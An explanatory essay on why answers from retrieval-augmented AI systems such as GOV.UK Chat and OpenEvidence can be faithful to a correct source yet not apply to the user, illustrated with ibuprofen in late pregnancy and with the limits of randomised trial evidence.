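# Why an AI answer backed by a correct source may not apply to the person asking

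## How AI systems answer from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection and a language model writes its answer from them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. Without retrieval, it answers from what it learned in training. With RAG, a hospital or tax office can have the same model answer from documents the institution has chosen, and the reader usually gets links to them. Such an answer may repeat its source correctly and still be wrong for the reader, whose health, location or legal status may differ from what the source assumes.

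### From documents to an answer

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is a convenient example because its builders have described it in some detail. It answers the public's questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, using only the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The main figures are in *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

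Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. A filter removes documents that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 of the website's more than 700,000 pages. The system then splits each page at its headings into passages called chunks, producing about 700,000 in total, or an average of seven per page. One reason for splitting pages is that a language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, according to the UK government's guidance note *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025. Another is that a short passage on one subject is easier to match with a question than a long page covering many.

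A separate program, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. The model places texts with similar meanings near one another, so "help with nursery fees" should be close to a passage on childcare costs even though they share almost no words. The system stores all these vectors in a database.

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages nearest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *p*:

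cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The cosine similarity between the question's vector and a passage's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system ranks the passages by this number and keeps the top few; its designers choose how many. The experiments in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used five passages per question, while those in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen. Many systems then re-rank the passages they have found. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes weighting the site's document types so that more current material moves up the list.

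In the last stage, the system combines the passages and the question into one prompt, the text that the language model receives. In the chunking experiments just mentioned, the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 was a single instruction to answer from the context, followed by the passages and the question. GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, labels each passage with its headings and a description of the page it came from. It instructs the model to rely on GOV.UK guidance alone and to cite the pages it uses, but nothing in the mechanism prevents the model from mixing in something it learned in training. A language model also checks the draft for tone, quality and any advice that the service should not give. The user then sees the answer, with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

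### Why developers adopted it

A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training, and retraining it is slow and expensive. With RAG, the publisher can update the document without retraining the model. Each time GOV.UK publishes or updates a page, the new text goes into its chatbot's index, and withdrawing a document is no harder. Such updates can matter a lot in medicine. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate by Shigeto Yonemura, a doctor and a leading authority on Japanese medical law, that about a fifth of the content of authoritative medical sources goes out of date within five years.

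Developers also wanted answers that a reader could check. When a recommendation comes with a reference, a doctor can open it instead of having only the recommendation to go on. Kim and colleagues give the ability to check answers as one of the two main reasons for the spread of RAG in medicine, along with how fast medical knowledge changes. Members of the public seem to value it too. In the trials of GOV.UK Chat, users appreciated the features that let them compare an answer with its source.

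The third hope was that retrieval would reduce hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce, because a model given the right page can draw its answer from that page. The evidence for this is more mixed. Ishihara and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but also a 2025 study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, which found that some remained.

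Kim and colleagues put 200 medical questions to two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without retrieval, and eighteen medical experts judged the results. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, meaning that they supported at least part of something a good answer had to contain. Retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of the answers by up to 6% and their completeness by up to 5%. When the researchers filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the questions before searching, Llama's score on one harder set of examination questions rose by 12%. Both models are old, so the exact losses are probably a poor guide to current systems, but even a better model still depends on good passages when it answers from retrieved documents.

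The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the share of GOV.UK Chat's answers rated accurate rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. The team credits its own changes and better underlying models. Many of the failed answers addressed one part of a question and missed another.

### Where people use it

*AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) describes the product of OpenEvidence, an American company founded in 2022, as an AI search service that helps doctors find information in medical journals. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* in October 2026 of how it is used. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the service had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, about 950,000 American clinicians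 sent it some 270 million questions, just over half of them about clinical decisions.

*How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (Common Sense Family Doctor, 2026) illustrates the change in how doctors look up answers with a study from around 2000. Researchers watched 103 family doctors at work and recorded 1,101 questions that came up during patient care, and the doctors consulted a computer ten times.

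Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that the *JAMA* study measured use and did not test whether the answers were right, and that three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. The study did find that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. On those questions, clinicians are presumably least able to notice that a well-referenced answer does not fit the patient.

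Other evidence suggests that the habit is common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, nearly 40% of the doctors who responded used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, though that figure covers all kinds of AI tools. Research on RAG in health care has also grown quickly. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies that tested such systems. The most common task was answering clinical questions, but 140 of the studies ran their tests entirely offline, outside routine care.

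Lawyers have had commercial research tools of this kind for some time, including the ones Magesh and colleagues examined. Ishihara and colleagues are designing a RAG system for a more ambitious use. In Japanese lawsuits over medical treatment, doctors serve as technical advisers who explain the medicine to the judge, and the system could take over part of that work. The group has set out requirements but has not yet run experiments.

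Governments have moved from trials to public services within the past year. GOV.UK Chat opened to users of the government's mobile app in May 2026, after pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The United States launched America.gov in September. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), the site draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and attaches its sources. Other tools serve officials, such as HM Treasury's *HERMeS (HMT's Excerpt Retrieval Messaging System)*, which answers staff questions from the British finance ministry's internal documents.

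Customer service systems work in much the same way, searching a firm's help pages and policies, and the public chatbots also partly serve as customer service. The British government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, suggests that its chatbot could answer up to half of the questions from callers to call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day, though this estimate comes from the chatbot's promoter. Singapore's government, which began testing its own chatbot in August, has been more cautious. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) quotes officials saying that the chatbot does not replace helplines.

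### What it means for an answer to be supported

Builders of these systems need a way to check whether an answer is supported, or grounded, meaning that its claims follow from the retrieved passages. The Government Digital Service lists groundedness first among its six criteria for GOV.UK Chat and lists factual accuracy separately.

A common way to put a number on support is the faithfulness score. Ishihara and colleagues set out the version in Ragas, a software toolkit for testing RAG systems. The evaluator, normally another language model, breaks the answer into separate claims, decides for each one whether it can be inferred from the retrieved passages, and calculates:

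faithfulness score = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Suppose that someone asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain, and the system fetches the dosage paragraph of a leaflet for adults. The paragraph gives a dose of one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, an interval of at least four hours between doses, and a limit of six tablets in 24 hours. The model's answer makes four claims:

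1. An adult can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day.
2. There should be at least four hours between doses.
3. The limit is six tablets in 24 hours.
4. The pain usually begins to ease within half an hour.

The first three claims follow from the paragraph. The fourth may well be true, but the paragraph doesn't address it, so the evaluator counts it as unsupported and the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If the model had left out the fourth claim, the score would have been 3/3, or 1, the highest possible. The calculation uses only the answer and the passages, so no fact about the person who asked can change the score.

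### From a group of patients to the person asking

Doctors and researchers have debated for decades how to turn evidence about many people into advice for one, and following that debate requires three terms. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to either a treatment or a comparison, which may be no treatment or a different one. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the treatment, within the limits of statistical error. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between the treated and untreated groups. If 100 of 1,000 untreated people have a stroke and 80 of 1,000 treated people do, the treatment has lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, an average effect of two percentage points. A clinical guideline is a document in which a professional society or public body recommends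 what clinicians should do for a particular kind of patient, based on trials and other evidence. Medical RAG collections commonly include guidelines, and the collection Kim and colleagues used contained them along with textbooks and research papers.

All of these describe groups or kinds of people, as does the ibuprofen leaflet. If the person with back pain is thirty weeks pregnant, the three supported claims still describe the ordinary adult dose accurately, and the score is still 1. Yet she should not follow them, because doctors advise against ibuprofen at that stage. The editors made the same point about OpenEvidence in the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study, warning that a reference does not guarantee that the system has interpreted it properly or that it applies to the patient, according to a French-language medical site (*OpenEvidence*, 2026).

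The difficulty is just as common outside medicine. The launch announcement for GOV.UK Chat includes the sample question "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" A page of guidance can answer the first half for everybody, but the second half depends on who is asking, and the chatbot has no access to the user's records. In the pilots, some people wanted to speak to an adviser who had that access. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* describes a British government team that studied conversation logs from a RAG system connected to all GOV.UK content. The team found that a system that answers straight away can misidentify what the person needs.

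Retrieval can give the model the right document, and a faithfulness score can show that the document supports the model's answer. Neither shows whether the answer is applicable, meaning true for this user, in this place and at this time.

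## Accurate, supported, relevant, sufficient and applicable

Suppose an AI gives a woman who is thirty weeks pregnant the adult dose of ibuprofen. Much about the answer is right, and we need to define five terms to say exactly what is wrong with it. People tend to treat all five as qualities of an answer, which can cause confusion because four of them are relations. Support relates an answer to a text, relevance relates a text to a question, sufficiency relates a body of information to a question, and applicability relates a statement to a person.

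### The five definitions

A statement is accurate if it is true of the cases it was meant for. "Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day" is accurate because it is true of ordinary adults. Some researchers set a stricter standard. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026), a framework for testing language models on questions about rules, counts an answer as correct only if it matches the value that the rule sets for the quantity, jurisdiction, date and legal definition in the question. By that standard, Iowa's income limit is a wrong answer to a question about Oklahoma. This usage is reasonable, but it groups false statements with true ones that don't apply to the person asking, and the two need different remedies. Someone has to correct a page that contains a misprint, but correcting the dose won't help a pregnant reader if it is already right for the adults it was meant for.

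An answer is supported if its claims follow from the retrieved passages. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test in which a statement passes if a generic hearer would still affirm it with "According to [the source]" in front of it. Accurate claims aren't always supported. The earlier claim about how soon ibuprofen eases pain, for example, may be true without any support from the leaflet. A supported claim can also be inaccurate if the model draws faithfully on a source that is itself wrong, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) points out.

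A passage is relevant if it is about the question or contains something a good answer needs. Relevance is the loosest of the five notions and the one that vector search approximates.

Information is sufficient if it is enough to settle the answer. For RAG, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them, and that information is definitive. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence saying that he takes the train from Paris to Marseille does. Passages that contain a wrong answer can still be sufficient, because the test has to be run before the right answer is known and so uses only the question and the passages. When the question is what a particular person should do, the information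 also has to include the user facts, meaning the facts about that person on which the answer depends.

Applicability needs some notation. Write a piece of advice as "if C then A", where A is what to do and C is the applicability condition, which may be one fact or a long list. For a user *u*, the advice

- applies when C(*u*) is true,
- fails to apply when C(*u*) is false,
- is undetermined when C(*u*) is unknown.

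"Undetermined" describes the adviser's knowledge. The woman is pregnant whether or not she tells the system, so C(*u*) is true or false even when the system cannot determine which. If C(*u*) is false, A loses this justification but may still be right for other reasons. For example, a doctor may decide that a patient needs a drug that others in her position should avoid.

In *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly define a rule as applicable to a task when the rule's documented scope covers the scope of the requested answer. They add that correct facts can yield an answer under a rule that does not apply.

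### The ibuprofen example

The woman asks, "How much ibuprofen can I take for back pain?" and does not mention that she is pregnant. *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page the British NHS last reviewed in August 2025, gives the same adult dose as the leaflet in the earlier example, and that dose is A. Under a separate heading, the page lists eight circumstances in which ibuprofen may be unsuitable, including a past stomach ulcer, asthma, chickenpox and pregnancy. Another section, on pregnancy alone, advises against taking it unless a doctor or pharmacist recommends it. C is therefore something like "an adult who is not pregnant, has never had a stomach ulcer, does not have asthma, and so on".

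Medicines regulators are firmer about late pregnancy. The UK regulator, the MHRA (2023), reminded health professionals in *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* that women should not take ibuprofen and related painkillers after 28 weeks. The drugs can close a blood vessel in the baby's heart too early, harm the baby's kidneys, prolong the mother's bleeding and delay labour. The MHRA also advises doctors to avoid prescribing them from week 20 unless there is a clinical need. The US regulator, the FDA (2020), advises against them from about week 20 and tells doctors to avoid prescribing them altogether from week 30. Both regulators therefore advise against ibuprofen at thirty weeks, so C is false for her.

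The table lists five possible outcomes. "Relevant" describes the passages, and "sufficient" describes the information the system has. The other columns describe the answer.

| Case | Accurate | Supported | Relevant | Sufficient | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not mention the pregnancy. The system finds the dose paragraph and gives the adult dose. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She mentions it. The system finds the dose paragraph and the pregnancy advice, and still gives the adult dose. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
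| She does not mention it. The system finds only a passage on storing medicines, and the model gives the adult dose from its training. | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| She does not mention it. The dose paragraph has a misprint, twelve tablets a day for six, and the answer repeats it. | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A man with none of the listed conditions asks in the same words and gets the adult dose from the dose paragraph. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

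The man was lucky, because the system had no better grounds for advising him than for advising the woman who did not mention her pregnancy. It would have given both of them the same answer with the same link.

### Why support cannot guarantee applicability

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Support relates an answer to a text.
2. Many true texts hold only under conditions.
3. The conditions may be missing from the retrieved passage, or the user facts from the question.
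4. So support cannot guarantee applicability.

The man and the silent woman ask identical questions. If the system retrieves the same passages and writes the same answer for both, a faithfulness score must also be the same for both, because it depends only on the answer and the passages. But C is true of him and false of her, so no score of this type can distinguish their cases, however well it is designed. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show this. Premise 3 rules out the obvious improvement of including the question in the check, because the two questions are the same. Support may still well make an answer more likely to apply, and it remains worth having for other reasons.

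Premise 1 looks like a matter of definition, and it survives an objection about the word "you". Suppose the answer reads "You can take two tablets". "You" refers to the woman, and nothing in the leaflet establishes that she can, so a strict judge would mark the claim as unsupported and the support check would catch the error. Rashkin and colleagues do interpret each sentence in the light of the conversation, for instance by working out whom "he" refers to. But they model the conversation as an exchange between two generic speakers with no prior information about each other, and time is the only outside circumstance that counts. Some later instructions to judges are narrower. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) restricts the judge to the legal text supplied and rules out any outside knowledge of the law. Under such rules, a strict judge would have to reject "you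 can take two tablets" for the man too, and for almost everyone else who asks for personal advice. The model could also avoid rejection by writing "adults can take two tablets" and leaving the woman to apply it to herself. The objection does show that the missing step is the one from "adults" to "you".

One objection to premise 2 is that an answer which states all its conditions is true for everyone. This is logically correct. "If you are an adult who is not pregnant and has none of the other listed conditions, you can take two tablets" is true even for a pregnant woman, because it makes no claim about whether she can take them. When the conditions are few and the reader can check them, such an answer may be the best one available.

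But the list of conditions is rarely complete. The NHS gives its eight circumstances only as examples. Exceptions can also have exceptions. The FDA's warning doesn't cover low-dose aspirin that a pregnant woman takes under a doctor's direction, or drugs that go directly into the eye. Researchers who tried to write common-sense knowledge as logical rules met the same difficulty and called it the qualification problem. The woman also asked how much she could take. To get a dose from the conditional, she has to establish whether C is true for her, which is easy for pregnancy but may be impossible for an undiagnosed kidney condition. The conditional can therefore be true for everybody even though the advice in it, A, holds only for some people.

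#### Is it only poor relevance?

A sceptic could accept the argument but doubt that applicability needs its own name. Perhaps the dose paragraph was a poor match for a pregnant woman, and a better search would have found the advice on pregnancy. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. It tested six fairly small open-weight models on 959 multiple-choice questions, each about a specific time, place or entity. The researchers paired each question with a true passage about a different time, place or entity, such as a state's minimum wage in the wrong year. On questions that a model could answer correctly without any passage, the mismatched passage led it to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. Adding the right passage reduced this to 0.9%.

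Good retrieval, then, seems to prevent most errors of this sort. But Wang and colleagues' questions all specified what the models needed to know. If a question leaves out a pregnancy, no search can use it to favour the pregnancy advice. Similarity of wording is also a poor guide here, since a passage on the 2016 minimum wage closely matches a question about 2015 but gives the wrong year's figure.

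A system also can't just discard inapplicable passages as irrelevant. Fan and colleagues give an example from software licensing. Most of the Android operating system is covered by the Apache 2.0 licence, but the patches to its kernel, the core of the system, are covered by GPLv2. A passage about the patches can mislead a model that has to name the licence for most of Android, yet the same passage is the right source for a question about the patches. Better search will remove the inapplicable answers that come from irrelevant passages, but others come from passages that any sensible measure of relevance would rank highly.

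#### Is matching the user's job?

The argument concerns what a support check can establish, not who is to blame, so it holds even if the woman is responsible for checking whether the advice applies to her. That responsibility could fairly be hers, since medicine leaflets have always relied on readers to make this check. The NHS page directs readers to the packet and the pharmacist, and she knows that she is pregnant, which the chatbot has no way of knowing.

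We can also expect only so much of her. The full NHS page lists the exclusions a little below the dose, but a system that splits pages at their headings, as GOV.UK Chat does, can give the dose without them. She also has to know which facts matter. Pregnancy is a fairly obvious one, but many are not. *True, Relevant, and Wrong*, a blog post from the retrieval software company Pinecone, uses the example of a customer who asks an electricity company for a replacement toaster. The answer depends on the model, the date of purchase, the customer's region and the scheme that supplied the toaster, and the customer has no reason to suspect any of this. The example is invented and Pinecone has a product to sell, but the observation seems right.

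Regulators do not rely on patients alone to work out whether advice applies to them either. The MHRA asks health professionals to tell pregnant patients to avoid over-the-counter drugs of this type from week 20. The objection therefore supports only a sensible division of labour, in which users are responsible for the conditions they have seen and can judge.

#### Can a capable model fill the gap?

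Better models give the strongest reason to doubt premise 3. The risk of ibuprofen in late pregnancy is well known, and a current model very probably learned it in training. If the woman writes that her back hurts and the baby is due in ten weeks, a good model should work out that the risk applies to her. Even without a clue that she is pregnant, it could add a warning for pregnant readers, and quite possibly would for a drug this familiar.

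However, if two people type the same words and the system knows nothing else about them, even the most capable model cannot tell them apart. It can ask whether the person is pregnant or say that the answer depends on it. Otherwise it has to guess from how common pregnancy is among people who ask, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Even when the clue is there, the model may not use it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment with premises that the source did not support. Some gave a number that the model could calculate with, such as the price someone charges for each item, and others gave useless information, such as that person's birthplace. Models were less likely to flag the problem as unanswerable when they had a usable number. In one version of the test, the gap between the two cases shrank from 30 to 12 percentage points between the smaller and larger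 Gemma models, and from 20 to 15 in the Qwen family, but it did not close at any size tested. An adult dose is also a number that a model can calculate with.

Models also fail to act on what they can recognise. Fan and colleagues built sets of documents designed to lead models to misapply a rule. In 76.2% of the cases where a model gave the intended wrong answer, it correctly judged the rule inapplicable when asked directly. The models Wang and colleagues tested recognised only 62.4% of the mismatched passages as out of scope, and even when they did, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Both studies set out to provoke errors, and the models in Wang and colleagues' study are well behind the current best, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet the problem. A stronger model will probably reduce the number of cases that premise 3 describes, but it cannot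 eliminate them.

### Three kinds of failure

Inapplicable answers fall into three groups according to what would have had to be different for the user to get the right one.

Sometimes an answer doesn't apply because the system relied on the wrong text. For example, a chatbot might retrieve a drug label from before October 2020 for an American who is 24 weeks pregnant. Labels at that time advised avoiding ibuprofen from 30 weeks, but the FDA has since changed this to 20 weeks. The right text also depends on the country. At 29 weeks, British guidance rules ibuprofen out, while American guidance still permits limited use if a health professional thinks it necessary.

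Feng found the same pattern in questions about Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own income limits for Medicaid. The model Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025. That figure is wrong, but it matches Iowa's current limit and two of Oklahoma's earlier ones. For each of the two models tested, more than half of the consistent wrong answers matched at least two documented rules in this way, so it is often impossible to tell from the answer alone which text misled the model, or whether any did.

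In legal theory, *Applicability of Legal Norms* (2004) separates internal applicability, which a norm has when the case falls within its scope, from external applicability, which it has when an institution must use it to justify a decision. A user's case may fall within the wording of two texts even though the office that decides it will apply only one. *Presuppositions and Consequences of Applicability* returns to the debate over whether the two forms of applicability always coincide.

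In other cases the system had the right text but lost or misapplied a condition when producing the answer. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One item in the article contains little more than the words "religious entities and temples of any cult" and a mention of their charities. The clauses above it specify which public bodies the article binds and what they may not do, so anyone who retrieves the item alone gets a list of organisations without the rule that applies to them. A condition can also reach the model intact and have no effect on the answer, as in the Android example, where the passage explicitly limits its licence to kernel patches.

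In the remaining cases, the system lacks a fact about the user. The source is the right one and states its conditions clearly, but neither the question nor anything else available to the system shows whether this person meets them. The toaster case is one example. Another is the pregnant woman who didn't mention her pregnancy, although if the system also separated the dose from the exclusions, the answer she got had two faults, and fixing either might have kept her from taking the tablets.

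Two existing classifications of RAG errors have no type for an answer that fits its documents but not its user. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen types, sorted by the stage of processing at which they arise. *RECTIFY*, a tool for diagnosing and repairing RAG systems (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026), has twenty-three. The closest types in *RECTIFY* are omitted qualifiers, facts assigned to the wrong period, and answers that pick one reading of an ambiguous question.

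RECTIFY might never classify the ibuprofen answer. Before diagnosis, it sets aside every answer that is close enough to the reference answer and grounded in the retrieved passages, on the assumption that such answers need no repair. In a test with 100 synthetic questions, this filter removed between 62 and 75 answers, depending on the search method. If the reference answer to the woman's question is the adult dose, the filter would remove her answer too.

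## Why an average trial result may not hold for one patient

The pregnant woman should not follow the adult dose because she does not meet a condition stated on the NHS page. Much medical advice has no complete statement of whom it applies to, because nobody knows exactly which patients the evidence holds for. Treatment recommendations rest largely on randomised trials, and a trial's main result is an average over one set of volunteers, in one set of clinics, for a limited time. Critics have long complained that these volunteers differ from the patients doctors usually see. They have also pointed out that an average reveals little about any one participant.

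### Internal and external validity

A trial is internally valid if its design and conduct eliminate bias, so that the treatment accounts for the difference between the groups. External validity is how far the result holds for people and settings outside the study. Random assignment protects internal validity, but it doesn't make the participants like other patients. As Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) point out in *Making trials matter*, a trial can therefore be free of bias and still have no relevance beyond its own patients, practitioners and setting.

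Researchers can judge a trial's internal validity largely from first principles. Rothwell (2006) writes in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* that external validity is harder to judge because it requires detailed knowledge of the disease and of how clinics normally manage it. Rothwell adds that doubts about external validity are one reason doctors underuse treatments that work. Misjudging whom a trial applies to can therefore harm patients, either by giving them a treatment that won't help or by denying them one that would.

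### What limits external validity

A trial's setting can change the size of a treatment's effect. In a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, British patients typically waited more than two months between their last symptoms and joining the trial, compared with three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. The operation prevents strokes mainly in a short period after the symptoms, so its benefit differed greatly between slow and fast centres. A British patient and a Dutch patient with the same narrowing could therefore expect different results because of the wait, which a description of either patient would not include.

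A trial's result also depends on which surgeons take part. The organisers of an American trial of the same operation, in people without symptoms, accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records and rejected 40% of applicants. Rothwell compared this trial with 46 sets of results published over the following five years. Deaths from the operation were eight times as common in those results as in the trial, and the risk of stroke and death was about three times as high.

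Patients go through several rounds of selection, some of them before anyone applies the entry criteria. Rothwell imagines a trial of a blood pressure drug in a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure attend such clinics, only one of this hospital's ten specialists is taking part, and that specialist mainly sees young patients whose condition resists treatment. The entry criteria narrow the group further. Over 60% of 214 drug trials for heart attacks excluded people over 75, who have more than half of all heart attacks. In a trial of tacrine for Alzheimer's disease, 632 patients entered a preliminary phase, and only the 215 who improved on the drug went on to the main trial. Entry criteria can be less strict. One large heart attack trial recruited 90% of the patients who arrived in time with a clear diagnosis and no reason to avoid the drug.

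Strict entry criteria do more damage when doctors can't see them. Rothwell cites a review of trials that had led the US National Institutes of Health to issue clinical alerts, which are short notices to doctors about important results. The trials had an average of 31 entry criteria, of which the main reports listed 63% and the alerts 19%. Guidelines can also leave out criteria, because their message has to be short. A RAG system that searches only guidelines may therefore find no passage that says who was excluded from the trials.

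The treatment may also differ from what a patient would get elsewhere, for instance in the formulation of a drug or the type of anaesthetic. Sometimes the comparison group receives a low dose of the rival drug, which makes the new one look better. Many researchers measure surrogate outcomes, such as a blood test or a scan that they expect to track health, and some treatments have improved the surrogate but later proved useless or harmful. Even a direct measure of health may not capture what patients want. People with epilepsy, for example, care more about becoming free of seizures than about a change in the average number they have.

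Trials often follow patients for only a short time. Fewer than half of the schizophrenia trials in one review lasted longer than six weeks, although the illness usually lasts for years. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) that excluded people with recent heart trouble and followed the rest for only about eight months. More of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks and similar events, but this was attributed to a protective effect of the comparison drug. The risk became undeniable only in a later, longer trial, and rofecoxib was then taken off the market.

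Trial patients usually seem to differ from ordinary patients. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covered 52 studies that compared the two groups in cardiology, mental health and cancer. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that the trial patients were unrepresentative or that the differences might limit how well the results applied outside the trial. Treweek and Zwarenstein cite a survey of people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The typical trial behind the main international asthma guideline would have admitted 4% of those with asthma, and the typical trial behind the COPD guideline would have admitted 5% of those with COPD. These numbers show that trial patients are different, but not that they respond differently to treatment. The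 treatment effect changes only if the two groups differ in an effect modifier, a characteristic that alters how large the effect is.

Patients who meet a trial's entry criteria may still differ from its participants, so the criteria may not be enough to serve as the applicability condition C. In *Translating evidence into practice*, Averitt, Weng and colleagues (2020) compared the participants in each of four drug trials with patients in Columbia University hospital records who met that trial's published criteria. The two groups differed in most of the recorded characteristics, and applying the criteria sometimes made the differences larger. Participants in one diabetes trial had had the disease for an average of 8.7 years, compared with 3.3 years for the hospital patients who met its criteria. Part of that difference could be an artefact, because one hospital's records may not include diagnoses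 made elsewhere.

Patients with similar recorded characteristics can face very different risks. Rothwell compares two trials of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The participants differed in heart rhythm but were fairly similar in age, medical history and other recorded characteristics. Bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in one trial as in the other, even after adjustment for the recorded differences. Rothwell concludes that how patients were referred and diagnosed is often more informative than a list of their characteristics.

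### What an average conceals

Suppose that a trial has none of these faults and its participants represent all patients perfectly. Researchers give a drug to 100 people and nothing to another 100. Fifty of the treated people recover and forty of the untreated, so the drug's average effect, leaving chance aside, is ten extra recoveries per hundred people. The drug could have produced this result by helping ten people and making no difference to the other ninety, or by helping thirty and harming twenty.

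Patients fall into four groups, depending on what would happen to them with the drug and without it. The table shows two ways of dividing 100 patients among these groups.

| What would happen | Nobody harmed | Twenty harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug (helped) | 10 | 30 |
| Recovers only without the drug (harmed) | 0 | 20 |
| Recovers either way | 40 | 20 |
| Recovers neither way | 50 | 30 |
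| **Recoveries if all 100 take the drug** | 50 | 50 |
| **Recoveries if none of them does** | 40 | 40 |

Let *h* be the number helped, *m* the number harmed and *a* the number who recover either way. The trial supplies two equations:

*a* + *h* = 50

*a* + *m* = 40

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *h* − *m* = 10. With three unknowns and two equations, the trial determines only the difference between *h* and *m*. Since *a* cannot be negative, *m* could be anything from 0 to 40, and *h* anything from 10 to 50. A larger trial would estimate the 50 and the 40 more precisely, but it would not add a third equation, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it at the same time. Giving each patient both options in turn can help with a stable complaint such as chronic pain, but not when the outcome is death.

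This does not mean that large hidden harms are likely. For many drugs, doctors have good biological reasons to think that *m* is small, but those reasons come from outside the trial. Whether the hidden numbers matter to a patient depends on what else anyone knows about her. If nothing distinguishes her from the trial participants, the drug offers her a 50% chance of recovery instead of 40%, which is the main argument for relying on averages. But if she has weak kidneys and so do all twenty people harmed, the average would lead her doctor to the wrong treatment.

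### From the participants to someone else

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has argued that even a flawless trial supports less than people usually take from it. Pearce, Raman and Turner (2015), in *Randomised trials in context*, summarise the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In a well-run trial, the treated group did better than the untreated group by more than chance would explain.
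2. So the treatment had a good effect on at least some of the participants.
3. A doctor wants to know whether it will work for someone who was not a participant.
4. That does not follow from step 2 without a further premise about how the treatment would act in the new person.

In the example above, step 2 amounts to the claim that *h* is at least 10. The missing premise might be that the patient's second illness does not block the drug, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the trial. Cartwright thinks people usually neglect this evidence. Medicine has detailed checklists for whether a trial is free of bias, but few accounts of what would count as good evidence for the extra premise. She also considers the usual request for "similar" populations confused and wasteful, since no two groups are alike in every respect and most differences are irrelevant to the treatment.

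The argument seems logically right, but how much it matters in practice depends on how hard the extra premise is to establish. Petticrew and Chalmers replied that the evidence is often readily available. Doctors already know, for example, that children absorb and break down many drugs differently from adults, so they don't need a new study to be wary of giving a child a treatment tested only on adults.

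### Evidence-based medicine and clinical expertise

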